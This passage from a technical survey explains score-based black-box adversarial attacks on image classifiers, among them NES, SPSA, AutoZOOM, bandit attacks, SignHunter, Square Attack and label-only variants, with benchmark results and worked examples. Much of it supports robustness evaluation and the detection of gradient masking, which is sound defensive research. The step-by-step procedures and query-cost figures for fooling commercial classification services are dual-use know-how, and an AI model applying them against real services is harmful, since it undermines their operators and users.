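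The attacker then draws new directions at the new image and repeats the process. The useful parts of successive estimates point the same way, so they add up, while the random errors partly cancel. In the test on Inception v3, the median attack used 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the sum of all the estimates would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it.

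A single estimate made with all 11,550 queries would have the same cosine. Splitting them into steps lets the attacker follow the gradient as it changes. The attack loses some progress when pixel values reach the limit of the budget. Ilyas and colleagues also used momentum, which carries part of the earlier estimates into each new step and so averages out some of the noise.

### How many signs one step needs

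*Prior Convictions* tested how accurate a gradient estimate has to be. The experiment used 1,000 random ImageNet images and a single FGSM step with ε = 0.05. For each image, the researchers used the correct gradient sign for a fixed percentage of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest. In one version, they chose which values got the correct sign at random, and in the other, they chose the values with the steepest slopes. They counted how many images the classifier got wrong.

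With correct signs for a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values, the step caused errors on more than 60% of the images. About half of the remaining signs were right by chance, so roughly 60% of all the signs were correct. Under the linear approximation, the right and wrong guesses among the other 80% cancel, so the step has a fifth of the full effect. This makes it about as strong as a perfect FGSM step with ε = 0.01, which is often enough to fool an undefended network.

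*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) repeated the test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, counting only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Correct signs for the steepest 30% of the slopes were enough to produce an error rate of about 70% on all three datasets. The result therefore did not come mainly from images the network would have got wrong anyway.

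The experiment supports using rough estimates, but its estimates were much better than those from 25 random pairs. By the square-root rule, an attacker would need about 10,700 random directions, or more than 21,000 queries, to get a fifth of the full effect in one step on an Inception v3 picture. NES therefore has to repeat the step to succeed.

### SPSA and its use on masked defences

Researchers also used random directions to test defences. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall introduced in 1992. It works like NES with opposed pairs, except that each entry of a direction is +1 or −1 by coin toss:

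estimate for pixel i = [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / (2δvᵢ)

The attack averages many such estimates and uses Adam to set the size of each step. Uesato and colleagues defined f as the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit. An attacker can also calculate this difference from a full set of probabilities.

They compared SPSA with NES and ZOO by attacking a ResNet-50 network, normally 75% accurate, on 100 ImageNet images. The perturbation budget was 2/255, and each attack ran for up to 300 steps. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack.

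| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With 256 estimates per step, ZOO barely reduced the accuracy, while NES and SPSA more than halved it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZOO, which ran without its smaller attack space and importance sampling. NES and SPSA did equally well, and *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) also found that the choice of random distribution hardly matters.

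The main purpose of the attack was to detect gradient masking. A defence can include a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, and so defeat any attack that relies on backpropagation. SPSA needs only the outputs, and it compares images that are a finite distance apart. Uesato and colleagues ran it on two such defences:

- **JPEG compression.** The defence compresses each picture before classifying it. Against examples transferred from the undefended network, it kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255. SPSA reduced this to 0%.
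- **PixelDefend.** The defence adjusts each picture to make it more probable according to a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like. Gradients vanish on their way back through this long adjustment. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 was 75% against transferred FGSM examples and 10% against SPSA. Because the attack was so slow, the researchers could test only 100 images.

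Two other defences failed against attacks that used the networks' own gradients. The accuracy of a denoising network that had won a 2017 competition dropped from 75% to 0% on ImageNet when the attack treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network. The accuracy of a defence that randomly resizes and pads each picture dropped from 36% to 1% when the attack averaged over the random choices. SPSA was unnecessary in both cases. The earlier tests had been too weak.

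A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with PGD kept 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA. Only 0.2% of the images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD. This is good evidence that the network's gradients were not masked, though another kind of attack might do better.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reached similar conclusions at the same time in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, leaving out those with mathematical guarantees. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and his colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

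Their attacks used the networks' parameters, not scores. Where a step had no useful derivative, they ran it normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. JPEG compression, for example, returns nearly the same picture it receives, so they calculated the gradient as if it changed nothing. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The table shows accuracy under attack for the seven defences, as reported by their designers and as measured with the new attacks.

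| Defence | Images | Obstacle to the gradient | Reported | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Pixel values coded in discrete steps | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from patches | ImageNet | No derivative, partly random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | CIFAR-10 | Search for nearest neighbours | Not given | 5% |
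| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Random | Not given | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long optimisation | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Long optimisation | Not given | 55% |

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had an even higher reported accuracy, 80%. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so the masking made the network less robust as well as harder to test.

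Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A single step does better than an iterated attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

They cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as free of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this practice, arguing that defences based on random noise can pass the test and still appear robust because of masking.

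Score-based attacks became a routine check. The widely used attack library CleverHans included SPSA for models without useful gradients, according to an updated version of its *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) used SPSA to check whether a new network design was robust or merely hid its gradient.

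### AutoZOOM

Averaging 8,192 estimates before each step is affordable for researchers who test their own model, but not for an attacker who pays for each query. Tu and colleagues went to the other extreme with AutoZOOM, which usually takes a step after measuring just one random direction. Its estimator is one-sided:

estimate = b · [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β · u

Here u is a random vector of length one, β is a small distance and b is a scaling factor. The attack averages this estimate over q directions, which takes q + 1 queries because every estimate uses the same f(x). It uses q = 1 until it finds a picture with the chosen label, then raises q to make the change smaller. In the ImageNet tests, raising q above 4 gave little benefit.

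Tu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the estimator's average squared error and used it to choose b. With their choice and a large image, the limit is about four times the squared length of the true gradient. Estimating zero for every pixel would guarantee a smaller error, so the limit can't explain why the attack works. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is a better guide, because a step that points even slightly uphill can help, however large the estimate's error.

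AutoZOOM also reduces the number of values the attack has to search. Like ZOO, it can optimise a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to the size of the picture. It can also enlarge the pattern with part of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. With 3,072 values instead of 268,203, the expected cosine from one direction rises from 0.002 to 0.018, measured against the part of the gradient that such patterns can reproduce.

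In the targeted test on 50 ImageNet pictures, all the attacks used patterns of the same size.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO with autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM with simple enlargement | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM with autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

ZOO used the same small space, so most of the saving must come from the random directions and how AutoZOOM steps along them. Still, AutoZOOM could not succeed on ImageNet within 200,000 queries without the small space. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the small space saved only 35% to 40% of the queries. The autoencoder added little, even though Tu and colleagues had trained it on about 9,000 pictures from the same ten classes as the test pictures. When each attack first succeeded, AutoZOOM's changes to the pictures were about three times as large as ZOO's.

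### Bandits and priors

At each step, NES estimates the gradient from new measurements alone. Momentum carries earlier estimates into the change to the picture, but they don't improve the new estimate. *Prior Convictions* argues that such an estimate is nearly the best an attacker can make without prior knowledge of the gradient. It compares NES with least squares, the standard way to estimate many unknowns from a few measurements, and proves that the gap between them shrinks as the number of pixels grows. The proven limit on the gap is too loose to be useful for 100 queries on an ImageNet picture. But the conclusion is plausible, because the two methods give the same direction when the measured directions are equally long and at right angles, and random directions almost meet both conditions.

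An attacker does know something about the gradient in advance, however, and the paper uses two such facts, which it calls priors:

- **The time prior.** The gradient changes little from one step to the next. Along the path of an NES attack, successive gradients typically had a cosine of about 0.9, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images.
- **The tile prior.** Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. The researchers replaced each slope with the average over a square tile, and the result still pointed in much the same direction as the original gradient. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels reduce the number of unknown slopes by a factor of 36.

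The attack treats gradient estimation as a bandit problem, in which a player chooses an action each round and learns only the payoff of that action. It keeps a running estimate v of the gradient, with one entry per tile and colour. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two candidates, v + δu and v − δu.
2. Enlarge both to the size of the picture, move the picture a short distance h along each, and read the loss. This takes two queries.
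3. Calculate Δ = [loss for the first candidate − loss for the second] / (δh) · u, and move v in that direction.
4. Take a small step on the picture using v, and keep v for the next round.

For an L2 budget, the third step simply adds a multiple of Δ to v. For a max-norm budget, each entry of v must stay between −1 and 1. The attack converts the entry into a probability p = (v + 1) / 2 that the slope is positive, and updates it with a learning rate η:

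new p = p · exp(ηΔ) / [p · exp(ηΔ) + (1 − p) · exp(−ηΔ)]

If v starts at 0 and ηΔ is 0.1, p rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and v becomes 0.1. Evidence for a sign therefore builds up over many rounds, and one misleading measurement can't easily reverse it.

The main test was an untargeted attack on Inception v3 with 10,000 images and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the average number of queries on the images where NES succeeded. The bandit attacks also succeeded on harder images, and including those would raise their averages.

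| Attack | Failures, max norm | Queries, max norm | Failures, L2 | Queries, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, time prior | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandits, time and tile priors | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

With both priors, the attack failed much less often than NES and used about 2.5 times fewer queries under the max norm and about 3 times fewer under L2. The advantage was less consistent on other networks, for which the researchers kept the settings they had chosen for Inception v3. On VGG16 with an L2 budget, the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of the images and NES on 11.6%.

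### Later priors

A substitute model can also supply a prior. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) draws directions that lean towards the substitute's gradient:

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

Here v is the substitute's gradient scaled to length one, r is a random direction perpendicular to v, and λ sets how much the attack relies on the substitute. The attack first estimates how closely the substitute's gradient matches the target's and chooses λ accordingly. A poor substitute therefore weakens this attack less than it would a pure transfer attack, where the attacker cannot correct the substitute's errors.

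Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020) returned to a single FGSM step in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They modelled how strongly the slopes of neighbouring pixels are correlated, using only a few parameters, which they fitted with ten extra images and ten random directions per image. Their attack measures slopes along smooth wave patterns instead of random directions, calculates the most likely gradient under the model, and uses the sign of that gradient for the step.

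With a budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries, this step fooled Inception v3 on 75.0% of 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 68.4% for the bandit attack and 45.0% for NES. Successful attacks needed an average of 170, 204 and 448 queries, respectively. Giving NES the wave patterns raised its success rate to 53.6%. Sahu and colleagues tuned their own method for each network but used published settings for the other two, so the differences may be somewhat exaggerated.

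On MNIST, their estimated step did better after only about 75 queries than white-box FGSM, which takes a single large step based on the exact gradient at the original image. They attribute this to the information about other images in their model. The smooth patterns may also have helped by leaving out fine details of the gradient that hold only very close to the original image.

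## Searching for signs instead of gradients, 2019 to 2026

FGSM uses only the sign of each slope. The attacks of 2018 estimated the slopes themselves, but under a max-norm budget most then used little more than the signs. From 2019, several groups instead searched for the signs directly, or tried large changes to the picture and kept any that lowered the true class's score. The best of these attacks fooled ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a few hundred queries, while NES needed well over a thousand.

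### From slopes to signs

ZO-signSGD, which Sijia Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, still estimates a gradient. It measures the slope of the loss f along q random directions u and moves every pixel value by the same amount:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(average of [f(xₜ + ηu) − f(xₜ)] / η · u))

ZO-signSGD is similar to the NES attack, which also takes signed steps. In ZO-signSGD, however, all q directions share one query for f(xₜ), so a step takes q + 1 queries instead of 2q.

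*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, by Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly, treats the signs as the unknowns, so each pixel value changes by either +ε or −ε. For two pixel values, the permitted changes form a square, and the four combinations of +ε and −ε are its corners. For n values there are 2ⁿ corners. Under the linear approximation, the corner that FGSM produces is always a best possible change.

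An attacker who tries only corners changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in each query, so an image sent to gather information may itself fool the classifier. These changes also move the score much more than the tiny shifts used in finite differences, and they are large enough to store in an ordinary image file.

### SignHunter

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's attack, SignHunter, looks for a good corner by flipping large blocks of signs before small ones:

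1. Guess a sign for every pixel value, change the picture accordingly and read the loss.
2. Flip all the signs at once. Keep the flip unless the loss is lower than the best so far.
3. Do the same with the first half of the signs, then the second half, then each quarter, and so on down to single values.
4. Stop as soon as the label changes. If the search runs out of blocks, start again from the altered picture.

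Suppose a picture has four pixel values, the loss has slopes of 3, −1, −2 and −4, and ε is 0.1. The attacker doesn't know the slopes and starts with four plus signs.

| Query | Signs tried | Change in the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + | −0.4 | Starting guess |
| 2 | − − − − | +0.4 | Keep |
| 3 | + + − − | +0.8 | Keep |
| 4 | + + + + | −0.4 | Undo |
| 5 | − + − − | +0.2 | Undo |
| 6 | + − − − | +1.0 | Keep |
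| 7 | + − + − | +0.6 | Undo |
| 8 | + − − + | +0.2 | Undo |

The search ends with the same signs as FGSM. An attacker who flipped one sign at a time from the same start would need only five queries to find them, but after three queries the loss would still be 0.2 below its original value, while SignHunter has already reached 80% of the full effect. When SignHunter flips a whole block, steeper slopes count for more. In the third query, the slope for the first pixel value outweighed the slope for the second, which left the second with the wrong sign until the attack corrected it later.

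Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a completed search does at least as well as FGSM if the linear approximation holds. Completing the search for an Inception v3 picture would take more than 500,000 queries, but the attack rarely gets near the end. Successful attacks on that network took 579 queries on average, and at that point each block still contains more than 500 pixel values. This fits the earlier experiments in which a step with mostly random signs was often enough to fool a classifier.

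Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also considered a search in which the attacker learns how many of the n signs in a guess are wrong. Such a search might need as few as n / log₂(n + 1) queries, or about 14,900 for an Inception v3 picture. But the attacker can work out that count from the loss only if all the slopes are equally steep. In a test with 80 signs and equal slopes, a search of this kind found every sign after about 22 queries. When the slopes had two different sizes, it used 51 queries and still got four signs wrong.

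SignHunter did well against some defended networks. One was an Inception v3 network trained on adversarial examples from several other networks, the method of Tramèr and colleagues. With a perturbation budget of 0.0625, SignHunter raised the network's error rate from 26.7% to 40.6% after 20 queries and to 90.8% after 1,000, while transferred attacks had raised it to only 33.4%. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had set as a public challenge, SignHunter lowered accuracy to 47.2% with at most 5,000 queries per image. The best earlier black-box entry had lowered it to 63.4%, but those entries relied on transfer and made no queries. White-box PGD with ten restarts did only slightly better than SignHunter, lowering accuracy to 45.7%.

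### Keeping whatever works

The parsimonious attack, which Moon and colleagues published in 2019, also searches the corners of the max-norm box. It divides the picture into a coarse grid of squares, switches the perturbation in squares between −ε and +ε to find the combination that raises the classifier's loss most, then splits the squares into smaller ones and continues.

SimBA, from the same year, is simpler. It picks a direction, such as one pixel value or one smooth wave pattern, and takes a small step along it. If the score of the true class doesn't fall, it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. Each direction takes at most two queries. The directions are all at right angles to one another, so k accepted steps of length α give a change with an L2 length of at most α√k. For example, 625 accepted steps of length 0.2 give a change of length at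 most 5. However, later steps can't undo an earlier one that turned out badly.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, kept the squares but let them fall anywhere in the picture. Their attack is a form of random search, a method from 1963:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and in each stripe shift each colour by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Inside it, reset the shift of each colour to +ε or −ε at random.
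3. Read the scores. Keep the new square if it reduces the lead of the true class over its strongest rival, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with squares that gradually get smaller.

The first squares cover 5% of the picture. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves that area eight times, so on a picture 299 pixels wide the squares shrink from 67 pixels a side to 4. Each attempt uses one query, and the attack doesn't use gradients.

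### Why squares suit convolutional networks

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that a network slides across the picture, computing a weighted sum at each position. A change to the picture can shift that sum the most when it covers the whole grid. Suppose an attacker may alter 36 pixels. A 6 by 6 square fully covers a 3 by 3 filter at 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle at 14, and a 3 by 12 rectangle at 10, while 36 scattered pixels would usually cover none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the shape closest to one, always fully covers the filter at the most positions.

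The argument is only a rough guide, because it concerns the largest possible change in a filter's output. If a filter's weights add up to zero, as they do in many edge detectors, a uniform patch of colour changes its output only along the edges of the patch.

The experiments are more convincing. Every version of the attack tested on a ResNet-50 network fooled it on all the test images, so the average query counts are directly comparable. Changing scattered pixels took an average of 339 queries, changing rectangles took 93, and changing squares took 73. Giving each pixel in the square its own random sign raised the average to 153. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised it from 73 to 91. On another network, VGG-16, the median successful attack took one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successfully attacked images.

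### Success rates and queries on ImageNet

Two papers tested these attacks on Inception v3 with a max-norm budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image, counting any wrong label as a success. The last column of the table counts each failure as 10,000 queries. Otherwise, an attack that fails on the hard images can look more efficient than it is.

| Attack | Tested by | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images |
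|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | 74% | 1,536 | 3,737 |
| ZO-signSGD | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | 77% | 1,055 | 3,112 |
| Bandits | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | 93% | 1,010 | 1,639 |
| SignHunter | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | 98% | 579 | 767 |
| Bandits | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 96.6% | 957 | 1,264 |
| Parsimonious | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 98.5% | 722 | 861 |
| SignHunter | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 99.0% | 471 | 566 |
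| Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 99.7% | 197 | 226 |

The papers used different versions of the network and different images, so the rows don't form a single ranking. But the bandit attack and SignHunter appear in both papers, and counting all images, each needed 1.3 to 1.4 times as many queries in one as in the other. SignHunter needed 2.5 times as many queries as Square Attack, a larger difference. The figures for the parsimonious attack come from its own paper.

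The settings of the rival attacks may have affected the results of other tests. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the rivals on an artificial loss function, and the bandit attack then failed on 95% of CIFAR-10 images, probably more because of the tuning than the attack itself.

Searching corners is also an advantage mainly under the max norm. Under an L2 budget of 5, SignHunter succeeded on 77% of the ImageNet pictures and the bandit attack on 89%. SignHunter has to spread an L2 budget evenly over every pixel value, while other attacks can concentrate it where it has the most effect. Square Attack has a separate L2 version that moves budget from one square to another. It failed on 7.1% of the images, compared with 9.8% for the bandit attack and 35.5% for SimBA.

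Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) made a more independent comparison in *BlackboxBench*, running 16 score-based attacks in one framework with a tighter perturbation budget of 0.03 and the same limit of 10,000 queries. Against ResNet-50, Square Attack was the best of the random-search attacks, and SignHunter was the best of those they class as gradient estimators, which include NES, ZO-signSGD and the bandit attack. When they raised the perturbation budget to 32/255, every attack reached 100% success except NES, which reached 79%.

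Targeted attacks still needed far more queries than untargeted ones. Zheng and colleagues raised the limit for targeted attacks to 100,000 queries because most of the attacks failed on every image with 10,000.

Researchers obtained nearly all these figures by attacking networks they ran themselves. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) tested attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than research papers suggest. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency. Recent papers often report success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but these rates poorly predict what an attacker would achieve against a real service.

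### Square Attack in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein, two of Square Attack's developers, made it the black-box part of AutoAttack in 2020. The other attacks in that suite follow the network's gradient, so gradient masking can defeat them. NES and the bandit attack are somewhat vulnerable to it too, because they measure slopes over very short distances. Square Attack compares images that differ by up to twice the budget in any pixel value, so it is largely unaffected by the shape of the loss between them.

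The table shows the accuracy of three MNIST networks under PGD and under one run of Square Attack. The first network was trained on max-norm adversarial examples and attacked with an L2 budget of 2.5. The other two used defences that restrain the logits during training, and were attacked with a max-norm budget of 0.3.

| Network | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
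| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |

PGD used 100 restarts on the first network and up to 10,000 on the others. A researcher who ran PGD only once would have concluded that all three defences worked. SignHunter would not have exposed their weakness either, because the three networks kept accuracies of 94.9%, 62.1% and 65.7% against it.

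Square Attack was also useful where masking was not the main concern. On a robust MNIST network called TRADES, 50 runs reduced accuracy to 92.58%, below the 93.33% that the best white-box attack had reached. Square Attack has only one setting to choose, the size of the first squares, so it is practical for a test that must run unchanged on every new defence.

### Queries guided by a substitute

An attacker who has a substitute model can use its gradient to decide what to try on the target. P-RGF, the 2019 attack described in the previous section, draws random directions that lean towards the substitute's gradient. Even a mediocre substitute can save many queries. Suppose its gradient has a cosine of only 0.05 with the target's, which puts the two about 87 degrees apart. Without the substitute, an attacker would need about 670 random directions to estimate the target's gradient that well for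 an Inception v3 picture. Computing the substitute's gradient takes no queries to the target, and two queries are enough to check that it points the right way.

Other attacks use several substitutes. Some search for the target's gradient only among combinations of the substitutes' gradients. Others create the altered picture using all the substitutes together and use the queries to adjust each one's weight. With ten substitutes, the attacker has to find ten unknowns instead of hundreds of thousands.

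In tests by Zheng and colleagues, P-RGF and three other attacks that use a substitute model had the highest success rates and needed the fewest queries. MCG was the best of the four overall. But the group's lead was small when the perturbation limit was very tight. At a limit of 1/255, MCG and Square Attack, which uses no substitute, both succeeded on 31% of images.

The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to train the substitute. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that this is large for ImageNet. An attacker can often download a suitable network instead, but only if the target does a common task.

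*TransferBench* (2025) raises a more serious objection to attacks that combine several substitutes and refine the result with a few queries. It argues that earlier tests were biased towards easy cases, paid too little attention to the choice of substitutes and to robust targets, and did not check whether the queries were needed. If the substitutes closely resemble the target, a transferred picture will often work at the first attempt, and a low query count then reflects the resemblance more than the search.

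### Score-based attacks inside a diffusion model

Most of the attacks so far limit how much each pixel value may change. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, dropped that limit and required only that the picture look natural. They used Stable Diffusion, which is a diffusion model. Diffusion models create pictures by removing noise step by step, and Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture called a latent.

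The method adds noise to a photograph's latent by reversing the last five of 20 denoising steps, then runs those five steps again to remove it. Before the first of them and after each one, it runs a score-based attack on the latent, with up to 60 or 120 queries to the target each time, or at most 360 or 720 per photograph. The remaining denoising steps tend to turn whatever the attack has added into plausible detail.

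Chen and colleagues tried six attacks from 2018 to 2020 in this role on 1,000 photographs and eleven classifiers. The classifiers were right on 89.4% of the unaltered photographs. The table gives their average accuracy under attack.

| Attack on the latent | Up to 360 queries | Up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
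| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

The attacks rank in almost the reverse of their order on pixels. NES and ZO-signSGD, the weakest against Inception v3, do best here, and Square Attack comes fifth. Chen and colleagues observe that attacks do better when every query changes the whole latent rather than a small part of it. Square Attack may also lose its main advantage, because a square in the latent doesn't reach the classifier as a plain square of colour. And the query limit is much lower than the one Square Attack was designed for, although on pixels the attack did well even within its first 200 queries.

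Two additions made the attacks stronger. One steers the diffusion model towards the class that the target classifier currently ranks second, which takes one extra query per step. This addition let ZO-signSGD reduce accuracy to 6.1%, but it made the pictures less natural by a standard statistical measure. Some pictures could also take on visible features of the other class, in which case the new label is not simply a mistake. The other addition slightly alters the text prompt that guides the diffusion model. It preserved picture quality much better but used up to 61 extra queries per step.

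The attack also reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained networks from 83.2% to 9.6% with up to 720 queries. These networks had learned to resist small changes to pixels, but the diffusion model can make large ones, so the drop doesn't mean that their training had failed at its purpose. For the same reason, none of these results can be compared directly with those at a budget of 0.05.

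### Vision transformers and other newer networks

Vision transformers, which appeared in 2020, split an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Zheng and colleagues found that one of them, ViT-B/16, and a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt, were harder to fool with most score-based attacks than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3, which dates from 2015 like ResNet-50, was sometimes just as hard to fool, for example with the bandit and parsimonious attacks.

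One suggestion is that the newer networks have smoother and less fragmented boundaries between classes. The evidence is a set of pictures of those boundaries around a few images, which illustrate the idea more than they test it. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt are also more accurate on ordinary photographs, at 81% and 84% compared with 76% for ResNet-50, and may simply keep most images further from any boundary.

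The diffusion experiments show a similar pattern. When attacked with NES on the latent and up to 720 queries, ResNet-50 kept 11.5% accuracy, three of the transformers kept between 13.5% and 19.1%, a fourth, Swin-B, kept 21.6%, and ConvNeXt kept 23.1%. But newer designs were not always more resistant. Two MLP-Mixers, which are newer than ResNet-50 and use neither convolutions nor self-attention, kept less than 6%.

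Square Attack also works against transformers, which suggests that it doesn't rely only on convolutional filters. In the same experiments, it reduced accuracy to 19.8% on ViT-B and 43.3% on Swin-B, both transformers, compared with 24.0% on ResNet-50 and 41.4% on ConvNeXt, both convolutional.

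## How much a confidence score helps an attacker, measured from 2018 on

The attacks in the last three sections all use confidence scores, so a service could block them by returning only the label. In 2018, that would have forced an attacker to make more than 200 times as many queries for a targeted attack on one ImageNet network. Label-only attacks have since come to need far fewer queries, so hiding the scores slows a patient attacker but does not stop them.

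### Labels have no slope

A classifier's label changes only at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. A finite difference compares the outputs for two nearby inputs, so if the output is only a label, the difference is zero unless the boundary runs between them. A confidence score changes slightly with almost any change to the input, so nearly every query gives the attacker some information.

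The table repeats the six probes of the three-input classifier from the earlier example, each changing one input by 0.01, and adds the same probes around (0.4, 0.3, 0.1), which is exactly on the boundary. A label-only attacker sees the labels but not the log-odds.

| Probe | Log-odds near the original input | Label | Log-odds near the boundary point | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input raised | 0.52 | Positive | 0.02 | Positive |
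| First input lowered | 0.48 | Positive | −0.02 | Negative |
| Second input raised | 0.47 | Positive | −0.03 | Negative |
| Second input lowered | 0.53 | Positive | 0.03 | Positive |
| Third input raised | 0.51 | Positive | 0.01 | Positive |
| Third input lowered | 0.49 | Positive | −0.01 | Negative |

Near the original input, all six probes return "positive", so the estimated slope is zero for every input. Probing in random directions doesn't help either, because the nearest point of the boundary is an L2 distance of 0.134 away and every shorter probe returns the same label.

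At a point on the boundary, the attacker can learn the sign of each slope from the labels, using one probe per input. The signs are the same everywhere in this model, so the attacker can then take the FGSM step from the original point to (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), which changes the label.

The attacker first has to find the boundary, which is easy given any input with the other label. Suppose the attacker knows that (0.1, 0.6, 0.1) is negative. The point halfway to the original, (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), is also negative, so the attacker next tries (0.4, 0.3, 0.1), halfway from there to the original. This binary search rarely lands exactly on the boundary, but each query halves the remaining uncertainty, so 20 queries reduce it to less than a millionth of the starting distance.

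### One network, three levels of access

Ilyas and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of how much scores help an attacker. They attacked the same Inception v3 network with three levels of access, each time aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class with a perturbation limit of 0.05. The last column shows what the queries would cost at Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand.

| Attacker reads | Images | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at the median |
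|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 100 | 90% | About 2.7 million | About $6,500 |

When the classifier hid every score except the top one, the attack needed about four times as many queries. Hiding the top score as well multiplied the number of queries by another 54. A service therefore gains little protection from returning only the top score, compared with returning no scores at all.

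The success rates differ much less than the query counts. The label-only test used only 100 images, so a measured rate of 90% is consistent with a true rate of about 83% to 94%, and the test doesn't show that hiding the last score protected any images from an attacker willing to make enough queries. The query counts come from particular 2018 attacks, so they are upper limits on what an attacker needs. A better label-only attack could lower the label-only count without any change to the network.

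### Attacking with only the top score

An attacker with full access to the scores can use the NES attack, which raises the score of the chosen class from the first step. An attacker who sees only the top score can't start that way if the picture shows skiers and the chosen class is "dog", because the service returns no score for "dog".

Ilyas and colleagues solved this by working backwards. The attack starts with a photograph of a dog and gradually turns it into the picture of the skiers while keeping "dog" as the top label:

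1. Take a picture that the target labels "dog" and clip every pixel value to within 0.5 of its value in the skiing picture.
2. Estimate the gradient of the "dog" score with 50 queries and take a step that raises it.
3. Reduce the allowed difference from the skiing picture, at first by 0.001 at a time, and clip the picture again.
4. If "dog" is no longer the top label, try a shorter step. If even the shortest step fails, loosen the limit slightly and tighten it more slowly from then on.
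5. Stop when every pixel value is within the budget and the label is still "dog".

The second step raises the confidence score for "dog" so that the third can afterwards lower it. If the service returns several scores, "dog" only has to stay on the list until the end, so its score can fall further during the attack.

### Attacking with only the label

For the label-only attack, Ilyas and colleagues kept this procedure and replaced the missing score with a substitute they could measure. They added slight random noise to the current picture 50 times and counted how often the target still answered "dog":

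substitute score = share of the noisy copies that the target labels "dog"

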